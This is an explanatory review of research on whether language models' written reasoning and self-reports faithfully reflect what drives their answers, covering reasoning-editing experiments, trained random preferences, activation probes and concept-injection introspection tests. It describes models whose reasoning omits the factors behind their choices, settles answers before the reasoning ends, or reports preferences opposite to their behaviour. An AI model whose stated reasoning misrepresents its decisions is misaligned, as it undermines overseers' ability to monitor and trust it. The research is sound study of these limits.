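| Llama 2 13B | 70.9% | 62.5% | 65.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.4% | 75.2% | 77.0% |

The last two columns are nearly the same, partly as a matter of arithmetic. On the easier science questions, Llama 2 70B was right about 92% of the time both with and without reasoning, so the two sets of answers had to agree at least 84% of the time, whatever the reasoning contributed. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model's reasoning is automatically less faithful, and advise against judging faithfulness by how often reasoning changes the answer.

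### An accurate account that the model doesn't need

Even a perfect measure of how much a model relies on its written reasoning would not show whether that reasoning is accurate. Suppose a small and a large model each choose one flat from each of 100 pairs. Before each choice, both write a comparison that gives price twice the weight of quietness.

The large model can compare the flats without writing anything. Removing its written reasoning changes only 4 of its choices, and a formula fitted to the choices it makes without that reasoning still gives price twice the weight of quiet. Its written account was accurate, but the model barely relied on it. The small model can't weigh price and quiet without writing them down, so removing its reasoning changes 45 choices. It also tends to choose whichever flat comes first, a tendency that never appears in its written account.

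| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that change without the reasoning | 45 | 4 |
| Choices decided by a factor the reasoning omits | 20 | 2 |

Larger models score as less faithful in the tests of Lanham and colleagues, which measure how much a model relies on the reasoning it writes, but as more faithful in tests that check whether an explanation mentions an inserted word. These results are compatible because a more capable model may describe its decisions better while needing the description less.

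### A task that requires written steps

The models in the 2023 and 2024 studies are now old, and few of the questions required them to reason in writing. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used a task that requires it. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model has to track the letters through 2 to 24 swaps, writing the full arrangement after each swap.

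Suppose the boxes start as A, B, C, D and the first swap exchanges boxes 1 and 2, so the model writes B, A, C, D. The researcher replaces that line with D, A, C, B, and the model goes on to swap boxes 3 and 4. If it relies on the written line, it will answer D, A, B, C. If it has kept track of the letters some other way, it will answer B, A, D, C. The researcher can tell which happened because every correct step is known in advance.

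The table gives results for the Qwen 3 models after tuning into assistants, with their extended thinking mode turned off.

| Model | Own steps correct up to the edit | Answer followed the edit | Correct on two swaps without written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 22.5% | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 93.4% | 85.4% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 96.2% | 91.3% | 46.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 88.8% | 94.1% | 44.7% |
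| Qwen 3 14B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 58.3% |

In Gemma 3 and Llama 3, larger models also followed the edit more often. Qwen 3 models of 4B and above scored about the same before and after assistant tuning, so the tuning doesn't seem to be the cause.

Xin's measure also depends on ability, but in the opposite direction from the earlier measure. To count as following the edit, a model has to carry out all the remaining swaps correctly. The 0.6B model rarely did this, but it returned to the true arrangement in only 3% of cases. It mostly made further errors or gave no usable answer. Its low score is therefore poor evidence that it relied less on what it had written. Across all 25 models tested, the score correlated at 0.99 with the accuracy of the model's own steps.

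To try to hold correctness fixed, Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. The 0.6B model's score rose to 43.5%, still far below the 14B's, and Xin concludes that size matters in its own right. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a model that gets the early swaps right can still fail on the later ones. The evidence is stronger that models of every size almost never recovered the true arrangement after an edit. With four or more swaps and no written steps, even the capable models did no better than chance (1 in 24).

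### The same two models on a different task

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) reports the opposite trend on two-digit multiplication. The researchers corrupted one of the intermediate products in the model's working and checked whether the final answer changed to match. The answer changed to match 66.3% of the time for the Qwen 3 8B base model (the version before tuning into an assistant) and 45.6% of the time for the 14B base model. On Xin's boxes, the 8B followed the edit 93.4% of the time and the 14B 97.3%.

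The difference probably comes from what the models can do without writing. The 14B got 80.5% of the multiplications right and the 8B 59.0%. The share of cases where the written working was sound but the model recalled the answer directly rose from 23.6% for the 8B to 40.3% for the 14B, whereas no model can recall the result of 24 arbitrary swaps. This compares only two sizes on one task, and the paper draws no general conclusion from it, but it shows that reliance on written reasoning can rise or fall between the same two models.

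The effect of an error also depends on whether the model can detect it. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested 13 models on partly finished maths solutions, some containing errors. According to Xin, the larger models lost much less accuracy than the smaller ones. A wrong sum usually conflicts with numbers that are still in the question, so a capable model can redo it. In the box task, the false arrangement looks as valid as the true one, and the model can detect it only by repeating every earlier swap.

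*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) tested models by cutting their reasoning short and found that larger models depended less on the final part and more on earlier steps. This result is also ambiguous, because the larger models might have memorized the answers or worked out the rest without writing it.

If larger models keep getting better at unwritten reasoning, they should need written steps on fewer tasks. Results on the two-swap problems already suggest this, and Xin expects models to eventually rely less on such short chains. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links unwritten reasoning to pretraining, since models that predict text better also reason better without a written chain.

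### When the answer comes before the reasoning ends

Models trained to reason at length often write far more than four sentences. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where such a model settles on its answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations, to predict the final answer partway through the reasoning. They compared the probe with an outside model given only the text.

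On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer of DeepSeek-R1, a 671B model, long before the outside reader could. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was over 90% from the start. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's and the reader's predictions improved together, which suggests that the model was still working out its answer as it wrote.

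Later reasoning can still change an early preference. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right only for an older version. At the 38th step, DeepSeek-R1 identified the version in the question, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed.

Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller models, from 1.5B to 32B, but only on the general-knowledge questions, because the graduate-level ones were too hard for these models. The probe could predict the 671B model's answers earliest. For the 1.5B model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Results for the 7B, 14B and 32B models were similar to one another, so the trend depends on the smallest and largest models. The five models also differ in more than size, because the four smaller ones are Qwen 2.5 models that DeepSeek trained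 to imitate the largest.

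## Models trained to hold preferences nobody told them

In most of the tests described so far, a model could do well by citing reasons that would sway almost anyone. Plunkett and colleagues prevented this by training models to follow random preferences. They used 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differ on the same five attributes, which for condos include floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute has a random weight between −100 and 100. A weight of −60 on ceiling height means that Macbeth prefers low ceilings. To work out what a character would choose, the researchers put the attributes on a common scale, multiplied each by its weight, and took the option with the higher total.

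The training data contained the choices but not the weights. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 decisions by each character, 5,000 in all. They then gave each model 50 new decisions per character and used logistic regression, as in the example of the two flats, to infer its weights. The inferred weights correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had mostly worked. In separate conversations, they asked each model to imagine making one of the character's choices and to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without stating the choice. They averaged ten reports per character.

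Macbeth is as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings, so a model can't guess the weights from common sense. But the training didn't instil the weights perfectly, so a model's choices may still partly reflect its original preferences, which it could guess from common sense. To check this, the researchers also asked the original models, before this training, for their weights and compared the answers with the trained models' choices.

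### Scoring a report

Suppose that a model's choices on Macbeth's behalf imply the weights in the first column of numbers below, and that the model might give either of two reports.

| Attribute | Weight in the choices | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Ceiling height | −60 | −40 | 70 |
| Natural light | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Walkability | 40 | 20 | −30 |
| Quiet | −80 | −70 | −40 |

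The score is the ordinary correlation, r. To calculate it, subtract each column's average from its entries, multiply the results row by row, add them up, and divide by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squares:

Report A: 17,320 / √(21,920 × 14,120) = 0.98

Report B: 4,360 / √(21,920 × 11,080) = 0.28

Report A understates most of the weights, but this barely lowers its score because correlation ignores overall scale. Report B gives the right direction for Macbeth's strongest like and strongest dislike, but it wrongly lists high ceilings as a like and walkable neighbourhoods as a dislike. Reversing every sign in Report A would give a score of −0.98.

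A correlation computed from only five attributes is noisy. Reports unrelated to the weights would average a score of zero over many characters, but the score for a single character would typically be about 0.5 above or below zero. Report B's 0.28 could therefore easily be luck, and only results over many characters are very informative.

### What GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reported

| Comparison of reports with choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
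|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Untrained model's reports against the trained model's choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained ("native") preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The untrained models' reports were almost unrelated to the trained models' choices, so common sense can't account for the 0.54 and 0.50. The models must have learned something they could report from the choices themselves. This pair shows no clear effect of size. The 95% intervals for the two scores, 0.47 to 0.62 and 0.42 to 0.59, largely overlap, and the two models were level after the further training.

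In the further training, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. No model saw the weights of the characters it was tested on, so it could not have memorized the answers. But some of the gain could come from learning something fairly superficial. The prompt asks for a number from −100 to 100 without explaining what a negative number means. A model that strongly prefers low prices might report 90 for price when the correct answer is −90. Examples of correct reports would teach it that convention.

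The test of native preferences used 100 new characters that had not appeared in any training, so the models relied on their assumptions about what, say, Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. Common sense can again inform both the choices and the reports, which makes 0.46 weaker evidence of self-knowledge than 0.54. But the improvement to about 0.7 shows that practice in reporting trained preferences carries over to untrained ones.

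Without practice, people do somewhat better than the models. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86 across their studies. A sample of decision scientists had predicted that people would know much less about their own weights. Nobody trained the participants' preferences into them, so the natural comparison is with the models' native preferences. On those, both GPT models start below the human range and end up inside it.

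Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that the models introspected. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) calls the controls against guessing strong but also notes that the models may be reporting stored self-knowledge instead of monitoring their decisions.

### When common sense is still available

Freedman and Toni did not use random weights, and their second experiment shows how much common sense could matter as a result. In a new conversation, they asked the same models only to score how decisive each attribute was, without choosing between the two drugs, policies or software products. Across all the models, the top-scoring attribute matched the one inferred from choices 61.3% of the time, compared with 61.0% for the attribute the models had named when choosing, so being asked about its own choice gave a model no advantage on average.

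The gap between the two GPT-5 models was also there when they only scored the attributes. These are the results without extended thinking:

| Subject | Named with the choice: GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | Scored without choosing: GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 66.5% | 51.1% | 78.7% | 47.8% |
| Policy | 80.4% | 55.4% | 81.0% | 46.8% |
| Software | 61.7% | 36.8% | 60.8% | 31.7% |

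GPT-5-mini's lead is larger in the scoring task on all three subjects. With extended thinking, it still leads on drugs and policy, but GPT-5-nano is slightly ahead on software. GPT-5-mini may therefore be better at judging which attribute of a drug or policy should decide the choice, and its own choices may follow the same judgement. The difference between the two sizes can be explained this way without self-knowledge, though GPT-5-mini may still have some, because a model could also draw on its own priorities when scoring attributes.

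Some of the agreement in this experiment is also easy to achieve. When Freedman and Toni replaced one attribute of the drugs with the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in only 0.3% of cases, and the formula fitted to their choices picked it in 1.6%. The models correctly left packaging out of their reports, but anyone guessing would have done the same.

### Five sizes of Qwen 3

An earlier attempt to train a model on a behaviour and then ask it to describe that behaviour failed almost completely. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 to sort short strings of words by simple rules, such as whether the string contained "lizard". It learned ten of the rules to better than 90% accuracy, even on inputs designed to trip it up, but in 200 tries it never stated the rule. After training on correct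 explanations, it still scored 0% at explaining seven of the ten rules. When the examples were in the prompt instead, the 13B version of GPT-3 stated the rule correctly in 1 of 96 answers and the 175B version in 7 of 96, which is weak evidence that size helps.

Atkinson and colleagues made the first detailed comparison of model sizes using randomly chosen preferences. They followed the design of Plunkett, a coauthor, but used open models whose internal workings they could examine. They trained adapters on Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using the same 100 characters and settings for each. For 32 of the characters, they compared the preference weights inferred from 16 decisions with the average of 24 reports. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the two, calculated for each character and then averaged.

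Before training, faithfulness rose steadily with size across the five models, which the researchers tentatively attribute to common sense. That rise disappeared after the models were trained on random preferences, where common sense can't help. Every size, including the 0.6B, learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the intended weights and the weights inferred from choices. But the models' reports were less accurate than their choices. Only the 32B model began to regain the moderate faithfulness it had started with, and the 4B and 8B models ended up with clearly negative faithfulness scores.

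A negative score means a model tends to report preferences opposite to the ones its choices show. Someone who believed the trained 8B model's account of its preferences would predict its choices worse than someone who ignored it. Confusion about minus signs would not produce this, because a model that reported only how much each attribute mattered, without its direction, would average about zero on random weights. Atkinson and colleagues call the negative scores unexplained, though their experiments on individual layers offer a clue.

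The measurements are probably good enough for these conclusions. The researchers estimated five weights from only sixteen decisions, but they used the probability the model gave to each option, which is more informative than the choice alone. A choice at 98% implies a stronger preference than one at 52%. Very noisy estimates could not have had a correlation of about 0.9 with the intended weights. If the model's reports were unrelated to its weights, the average correlation across 32 characters would usually be within about 0.2 of zero.

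The comparison's weaker point is that Atkinson and colleagues trained only one model of each size, using a single random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). The recovery appears in only one of the five sizes, and another run might have put the 14B model above zero or left the 32B at zero.

### Accurate reports that came late

The 32B model did much better with different training settings. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and adapter size, and kept the best one. After 1,000 training steps, the match between the model's choices and the intended weights was already 0.82, but the faithfulness of its reports was only 0.25, about as poor as Report B in the invented example. After 3,000 steps, the match had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although training still included no reports.

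At 32 examples per step, that is about 320 choices per character at the first point and 960 at the second. GPT-4o needed only 50, each shown three times, to reach a correlation of 0.54, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because Plunkett and colleagues calculated a single correlation across all the characters. A researcher who stopped training Qwen 3 32B once its choices were good would have concluded that it could hardly describe its preferences.

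However, the 32B model's 0.83 is not directly comparable with the smaller models' scores. The researchers judged the 15 combinations of settings by the average of two scores, one for how well the model chose and one for how faithful its reports were. This means they picked the settings partly for making the 32B model report accurately, and they did not run the same search for the 4B, 8B or 14B models. A fair comparison uses the same settings for every model, and under those the 32B model only began to recover.

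Atkinson and colleagues ran a similar search on Google's Gemma 4, sampling 15 configurations across the small E4B model and the 31B. Only runs of the 31B combined good choices (0.9 or more) with faithful reports (0.8 or more). In every other run with good choices, faithfulness was 0.3 or lower. This supports an effect of size in a second family, though it rests on just two sizes and a modest number of runs. At least one 31B run also had low faithfulness, and the researchers compared it with a successful one. Gemma didn't show the delay seen in Qwen. Its reports either improved together with its choices or stayed poor.

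Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen 3 32B without written reasoning, and tested it both with and without it. Faithfulness collapsed early in training and recovered later when the model answered directly, but stayed comparatively high throughout when it reasoned in writing first. Both ways of testing ended up at similar levels. Early in training, the model may have been able to work out its preferences by writing through a choice, even though it couldn't yet report them directly. Or written reasoning may have pulled both its choices and its reports back towards common sense at that stage. The result comes from one run, and the researchers give no margin of error.

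### Early layers and late layers

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layers before it. Qwen 3 14B has 40 layers and the 32B has 64. Atkinson and colleagues suspected that a model can put a preference into words only if training stores it in an early enough layer. Under this hypothesis, the layers that turn information into a verbal answer already exist before fine-tuning. A preference stored after them can still affect the choice between A and B, but it comes too late to affect what the model reports.

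They looked for signs of this in the tuned 32B model by removing its adapter from one layer after another, starting from the bottom or the top of the stack, and checking at each stage how well the model's choices and reports still matched the intended weights. The match dropped five or six layers earlier in the version from step 3,000, which reported accurately, than in the version from step 1,000. The preferences had apparently moved towards the start of the network during training. A Gemma 4 31B model that reported accurately also kept its preferences in early layers.

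That evidence is only a correlation between location and accuracy. In a more direct test, the researchers controlled the location by training adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of Qwen 3 14B, which hadn't learned to report accurately when they trained all its layers. Its choices became a little harder to train but still matched the intended weights at 0.75 or better, and its reports were much more faithful than before.

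An adapter on fewer layers also has fewer trainable weights, and that alone might have helped. To test this, the researchers froze the early layers and trained the late ones instead. Training the last 20 layers gave a faithfulness score of about zero, whereas training the first 20 had made the reports accurate. When they froze only the first 5, 10 or 15 layers, the scores were negative.

Atkinson and colleagues speculate that training the full 14B model produces two versions of a preference, an early one that supports accurate reports and a late one that doesn't, and that the 4B and 8B models have only the late one. This would partly explain the smaller models' negative scores, because it accounts for their failure to report their preferences, but it doesn't explain why they would report the opposite.

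In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that the placement of an adapter matters. They trained Gemma 3 12B on the inputs and outputs of a function known only by a code name, then asked it what the function did. The model could rarely say when it had adapters on every layer, but it often could when it had an adapter on just one early or middle layer. The same held, less strongly, when the model had to identify an unnamed city from its distances to other places. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller adapter helps by keeping the model from overfitting its training examples. The reversed experiment on Qwen 3 14B makes that an unlikely explanation for the Qwen result.

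### How much of this is due to size

The layer experiments show that the comparison of sizes is not evidence that the 14B model lacks the capacity to report its preferences, because it reports them accurately after one kind of training, though not after another. It failed in the first comparison because the preference wasn't stored in the right place. Size may still matter indirectly, if ordinary training of a larger network is more likely to put preferences where the model can report them. Atkinson and colleagues observed the preferences moving to earlier layers in the 32B model but don't know why.

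The models differ in depth as well as parameter count. The 4B and 8B models have 36 layers each, the 14B has 40, and the 32B has 64. By far the largest increase in depth is between 14B and 32B, which is also where accurate reports begin to appear. If accurate reporting depends on where in the stack a preference is located, depth could matter more than parameter count. Comparing these five models can't separate the two effects.

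Even a small model can report some of the preferences it has learned. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a 9B Gemma 2 model to prefer gambles to safe rewards, using a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, on just one layer. When they asked the model whether it preferred risk or safety, or how it thought they had fine-tuned it, all of its answers counted as showing awareness of the new tendency. They chose the layer that gave the best results, but a much larger adapter on all the layers did no better.

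The task is far easier than reporting five weights. Bozoukov and colleagues got the same result without an adapter, by adding one fixed direction to the model's activations. A single push towards "risk" can make a model pick gambles and also answer "risk" when asked about itself. It could not give the model separate, detailed preferences for different characters, such as Macbeth wanting a large condo with low ceilings while Thor cares about something else entirely. So whether a 9B model can describe its preferences depends heavily on how detailed they are, and a finding that "only the largest model can do it" applies only to the task tested.

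The tests on Qwen 3 have similar limits. Preferences that people did not train into a model might not lie in a few layers, might not combine by simple addition, and would be spread over the model's original weights instead of a small adapter. The reports also may not be about the model itself. The prompt has it imagine being Prometheus or Gregor Samsa, so an accurate answer might reflect knowledge of a character's tastes more than self-knowledge.

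### Whether choices and reports have the same cause

Even an accurate report might not depend on the preference it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that training can change a model's behaviour and its reports by separate routes. Training on Macbeth's choices might make low ceilings count in favour of a condo and, independently, make the model more likely to write a negative number beside "ceiling height". The report would be true, but it would not change if someone later altered how the model chose. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing. A grounded report, one that the preference itself causes, is more likely to remain accurate in situations unlike the training.

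Atkinson and colleagues tested for grounding by checking whether the same parts of a network produce both the choice and the report. They used two versions of the tuned 32B model, one from step 1,000 that reported poorly and one from step 3,000 that reported well. They gave each version a second, much smaller adapter trained on the choices of one new character. They kept 32 pairs of adapters for which both models chose well but only the later version reported accurately.

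The researchers then switched each small adapter on gradually and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the model's output, once for choices and once for reports. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions measures how much choosing and reporting rely on the same parts. Suppose an adapter's three parts contributed 4, 1 and 0 to the choices. The similarity would be 0.94 if they contributed 3, 2 and 0 to the reports, but 0.08 if they contributed 0, 1 and 3.

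The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. In the faithful models, the adapter also mattered most at the same layer, layer 38, for both tasks. In the unfaithful models, it mattered most at layer 38 for the reports but at layer 49 for the choices.

These contributions are estimates, so the researchers checked them with an intervention. They ranked the pieces of an adapter by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer pieces to recover a given share of the effect. The pieces that drive the choices therefore also contribute substantially to the reports, as grounding requires. This would not happen if wholly separate routes produced the choices and the reports.

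Part of the difference may come from the model versions the adapters were added to. The later version had three times as much training and could differ in other ways that affect similarity. Atkinson and colleagues found a similar difference, 0.21, in ten pairs picked at random rather than for their contrast in faithfulness, but those pairs used the same two versions. A test within the step-1,000 model avoids this problem. The model's reports were much better for some characters than for others, and across 100 characters, faithfulness correlated with similarity at 0.20. The interval runs from 0.01 to 0.38, so the relation is weak at best.

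The measure also can't show whether a particular model is reporting faithfully, because similarity varied widely among the faithful models and some scored no higher than unfaithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a few of these low-scoring faithful models might produce accurate reports through a process unrelated to how they choose. But the measure doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so it would work even if a model answered in code.

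All of these similarity scores come from the 32B model. The 14B model trained only on its early layers would make a useful comparison, because its reports became accurate without an increase in size. If its choices and reports also relied on the same parts of the model, grounding would depend on where training stores a preference rather than on having 32 billion parameters.

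## Reports about internal states, checked against the activations

The tests of trained preferences compared the model's reports with its choices, but reports can also be compared with the model's activations. Researchers either read a state from the activations with a probe or create one by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Then they ask the model about the state and compare its answer with the state they read or created.

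A model makes a claim about its internals both when it explains a decision ("price counted twice as much as quiet") and when it describes a state ("my interest in this conversation is 7 out of 9"). If it can't report a state that researchers can see in its activations, any accurate explanations it gives of its decisions may well come from common sense or stored knowledge. Success at reporting such states would be weaker evidence about where its explanations come from, because noticing a planted concept and keeping track of five weights could be separate skills.

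### Before and after the question

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built probes for four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They take no position on whether models feel anything. For wellbeing, they had each model answer 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once under instructions to be happy and once under instructions to be sad. The probe is the difference between the average activations in the two conditions, with each component divided by its variance so that high-variance ones don't dominate.

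Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (4, 30) in happy replies and (2, 20) in sad ones. The difference is (2, 10), and dividing each part by its variance, say 1 and 50, gives the probe (2, 0.2). Happy replies then score 2 × 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 on average and sad ones score 8. A new reply at (3.5, 22) scores 11.4, slightly on the happy side of the midpoint, 11. To check that the probes measured something real, the researchers steered replies in both directions along each one. A second model, shown one reply steered each way, picked the happier (or more focused, and so on) 63% to 97% of the time.

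The researchers tested Llama at 1B, 3B and 8B, Gemma 3 at 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, on topics from houseplants to job rejections. After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate its current state from 0 to 9. They asked in a separate copy of the conversation so that the questions couldn't affect later turns.

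The ratings and the probes often moved in opposite directions. Over ten turns, the average happiness rating rose by 0.70 points while the wellbeing probe fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Interest and focus showed the same pattern.

Asking the question also changed the model's internal state. The probe score at the start of the model's answer differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from the score at the start of its next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the score just as much, so the shift doesn't depend on asking about feelings. Every question required a single-digit answer, and the model may be in a different state before writing a digit than before writing an ordinary reply.

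The ratings followed the state after the question much more closely than the state before it. Where the link was positive and statistically significant, the later state explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings on average, compared with 2.0% for the earlier state. Some of this could be circular, because the activations after the question produce the rating, so the probe may partly pick up the number the model is about to write.

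A steering experiment on Llama 3B avoids that problem. The table shows how many points higher the rating was when the researchers pushed the activations towards the high end of a state instead of the low end.

| State | Steering only before the question | Steering from the question onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 0.04 | 1.36 |

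The model uses these directions when it produces a rating. But changing its state during the conversation made almost no difference to the ratings, except for focus, even though the change was many times larger than the normal variation between replies. Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last reply, instead of how it felt now, only slightly strengthened the link between its ratings and the earlier state.

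### What changed with size

Martorell and Bianchi estimated how each result changed when the number of parameters doubled. "Link" is the number of standard deviations the rating rises when the probe rises by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Change per doubling in size | Llama, 1B to 8B | Gemma 3, 1B to 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Link between rating and state before the question | +0.010 | −0.002 |
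| Link between rating and state after the question | +0.062* | −0.001 |
| Distance the question moves the state | −0.28* | −0.11* |
| Separation of the model's own rating from the user's | +0.08* | +0.05* |
| Correlation between ratings of different states | −0.18* | −0.07* |

The link to the earlier state did not improve in either family. The link to the later state improved only in Llama, where it was strongest in the 3B model.

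To measure how well each model separated its own state from the user's, the researchers also asked it how happy the user seemed and, in the third person, how happy the assistant seemed. On average, a model's rating of itself was almost as closely related to its rating of the user as to its rating of the assistant. This difference was greater in larger models, which also gave more distinct ratings to the four states. In Llama 8B, high ratings for impulsivity tended to accompany low ratings for focus (a correlation of −0.46), as expected from the meanings of the words.

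The reports differ with model size. The larger models' ratings look more like those of someone who can tell one feeling from another and themselves from the person they're talking to. This makes the ratings more plausible, but they don't match the model's state before the question any better than the smaller models' ratings do. These trends come from three Llama models and four Gemma models, all compressed to 4-bit precision, and might not hold above 27 billion parameters.

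### Planting a concept and asking about it

The best-known steering test is in Lindsey's (2025) *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. To get a direction for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations after a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words.

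At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The released models almost never reported an injection when there wasn't one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting something before it mentioned the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine released models tested, did best, but performance among the others was not strongly related to capability. Post-training also affected performance. None of the base models Lindsey tested did better than their false alarms would explain, and some older models did better in versions trained to avoid refusals. A low score can therefore result from a tendency to refuse the task.

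Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model to explain a decision. Lindsey made Claude answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally said the word was an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" direction into the activations before that answer, Claude often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it. Claude's account of its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations.

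*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* extends the injection test to several sizes within a family. It first shows that Lindsey's yes-or-no question doesn't work on small models. Injecting a concept into Llama 3.1 8B made the model more likely to answer "yes", even when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the effects on the two questions correlated at 0.999. Lindsey had found no such bias in Claude. In a yes-or-no comparison across sizes, a small model could therefore score well just by saying "yes" more often.

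The study used two tasks in which saying yes doesn't improve the score. In one, the model reads several numbered sentences and says which contains the injection. In the other, the researchers inject the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, and the model picks the stronger injection. They move the injection from sentence to sentence, so neither the wording of a sentence nor a preference for a position can produce a high score.

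Performance generally improved with model size, though the trend was not perfectly steady across all the tests. Llama 1B located the injection among five sentences no more than about 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, while the 3B model located it about 65% of the time and the 8B about 88%. When comparing the strength of abstract concepts, where guessing gives 50%, Gemma 4 scored about 85% at 2B, 90% at 4B and 95% at 26B.

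### How both results can hold

These percentages are each model's score at its best layer and strength. In a version with ten sentences, where guessing gives 10%, the three Llama models averaged only 9.6%, 14.4% and 16.8% over all the settings. The models rank in the same order, but the differences are small. Larger models also have more layers, so their best scores were picked from more settings. The trend in peak scores shows only that larger models can locate an injection under favourable conditions.

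The task is also much easier than rating a state. The prompt says that there is an injection, and the model only has to find it, not recognize the concept or rate it numerically. The task also doesn't involve the kind of natural variation that occurs during a conversation.

Llama 3B, which appears in both studies, could often locate an injection in text it had already read, but its ratings barely changed when Martorell and Bianchi steered its activations over the earlier conversation. The tests aren't perfectly matched, since the injection study tried much stronger pushes, up to 250 units at a single layer compared with 4 to 8 units spread over five layers. But it is quite possible for a model to have information about its earlier activations and not use it when asked how it feels. Larger models could therefore be better at locating injections without being better at using that information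 in their ratings.

Lindsey's results also suggest that reporting on internal states involves more than one skill. Claude Opus 4.1 was best at noticing injections made about two-thirds of the way through its layers, but its judgement of whether it had meant to say a word was most sensitive to injections slightly past the middle.

Training can also change which model size performs best. The injection study trained each Llama model on examples of locating injected sentences, using the model's own altered activations. Average accuracy rose to 60.6% for the 1B model, 34.7% for the 3B and 28.3% for the 8B, so the smallest model went from worst to best. Its initial failure can't have been due to too few parameters. The study also reports that the 1B model improved at comparing strengths, which it had not practised, but its accuracy rose only from 30.2% to 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

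### Noticing that something is odd

A model might pass an injection test by detecting that something is unusual, without detecting that anyone has changed its activations. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding a third kind of trial to Lindsey's experiment, in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a particular concept and related everything to it.

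Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had both passed the original test, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms. When the only options were injection and no injection, both often called the strange prompt an injection. The researchers then offered a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama 70B scored close to chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely passed the original test and failed the new one.

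This means that a rise in detection with size could come from larger models being more sensitive to anything unusual. The models may still have information about their states, because a prompt about an obsession changes the activations too, and a model could detect the resulting state without knowing what caused it. In the sentence-location task, a model can't get the answer from the text, but it could still get it by detecting that the activations are unusual in some general way.

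Even very large models often fail to identify the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen 3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its usable answers and named the right concept in 14%. Of the wrong concepts it named, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

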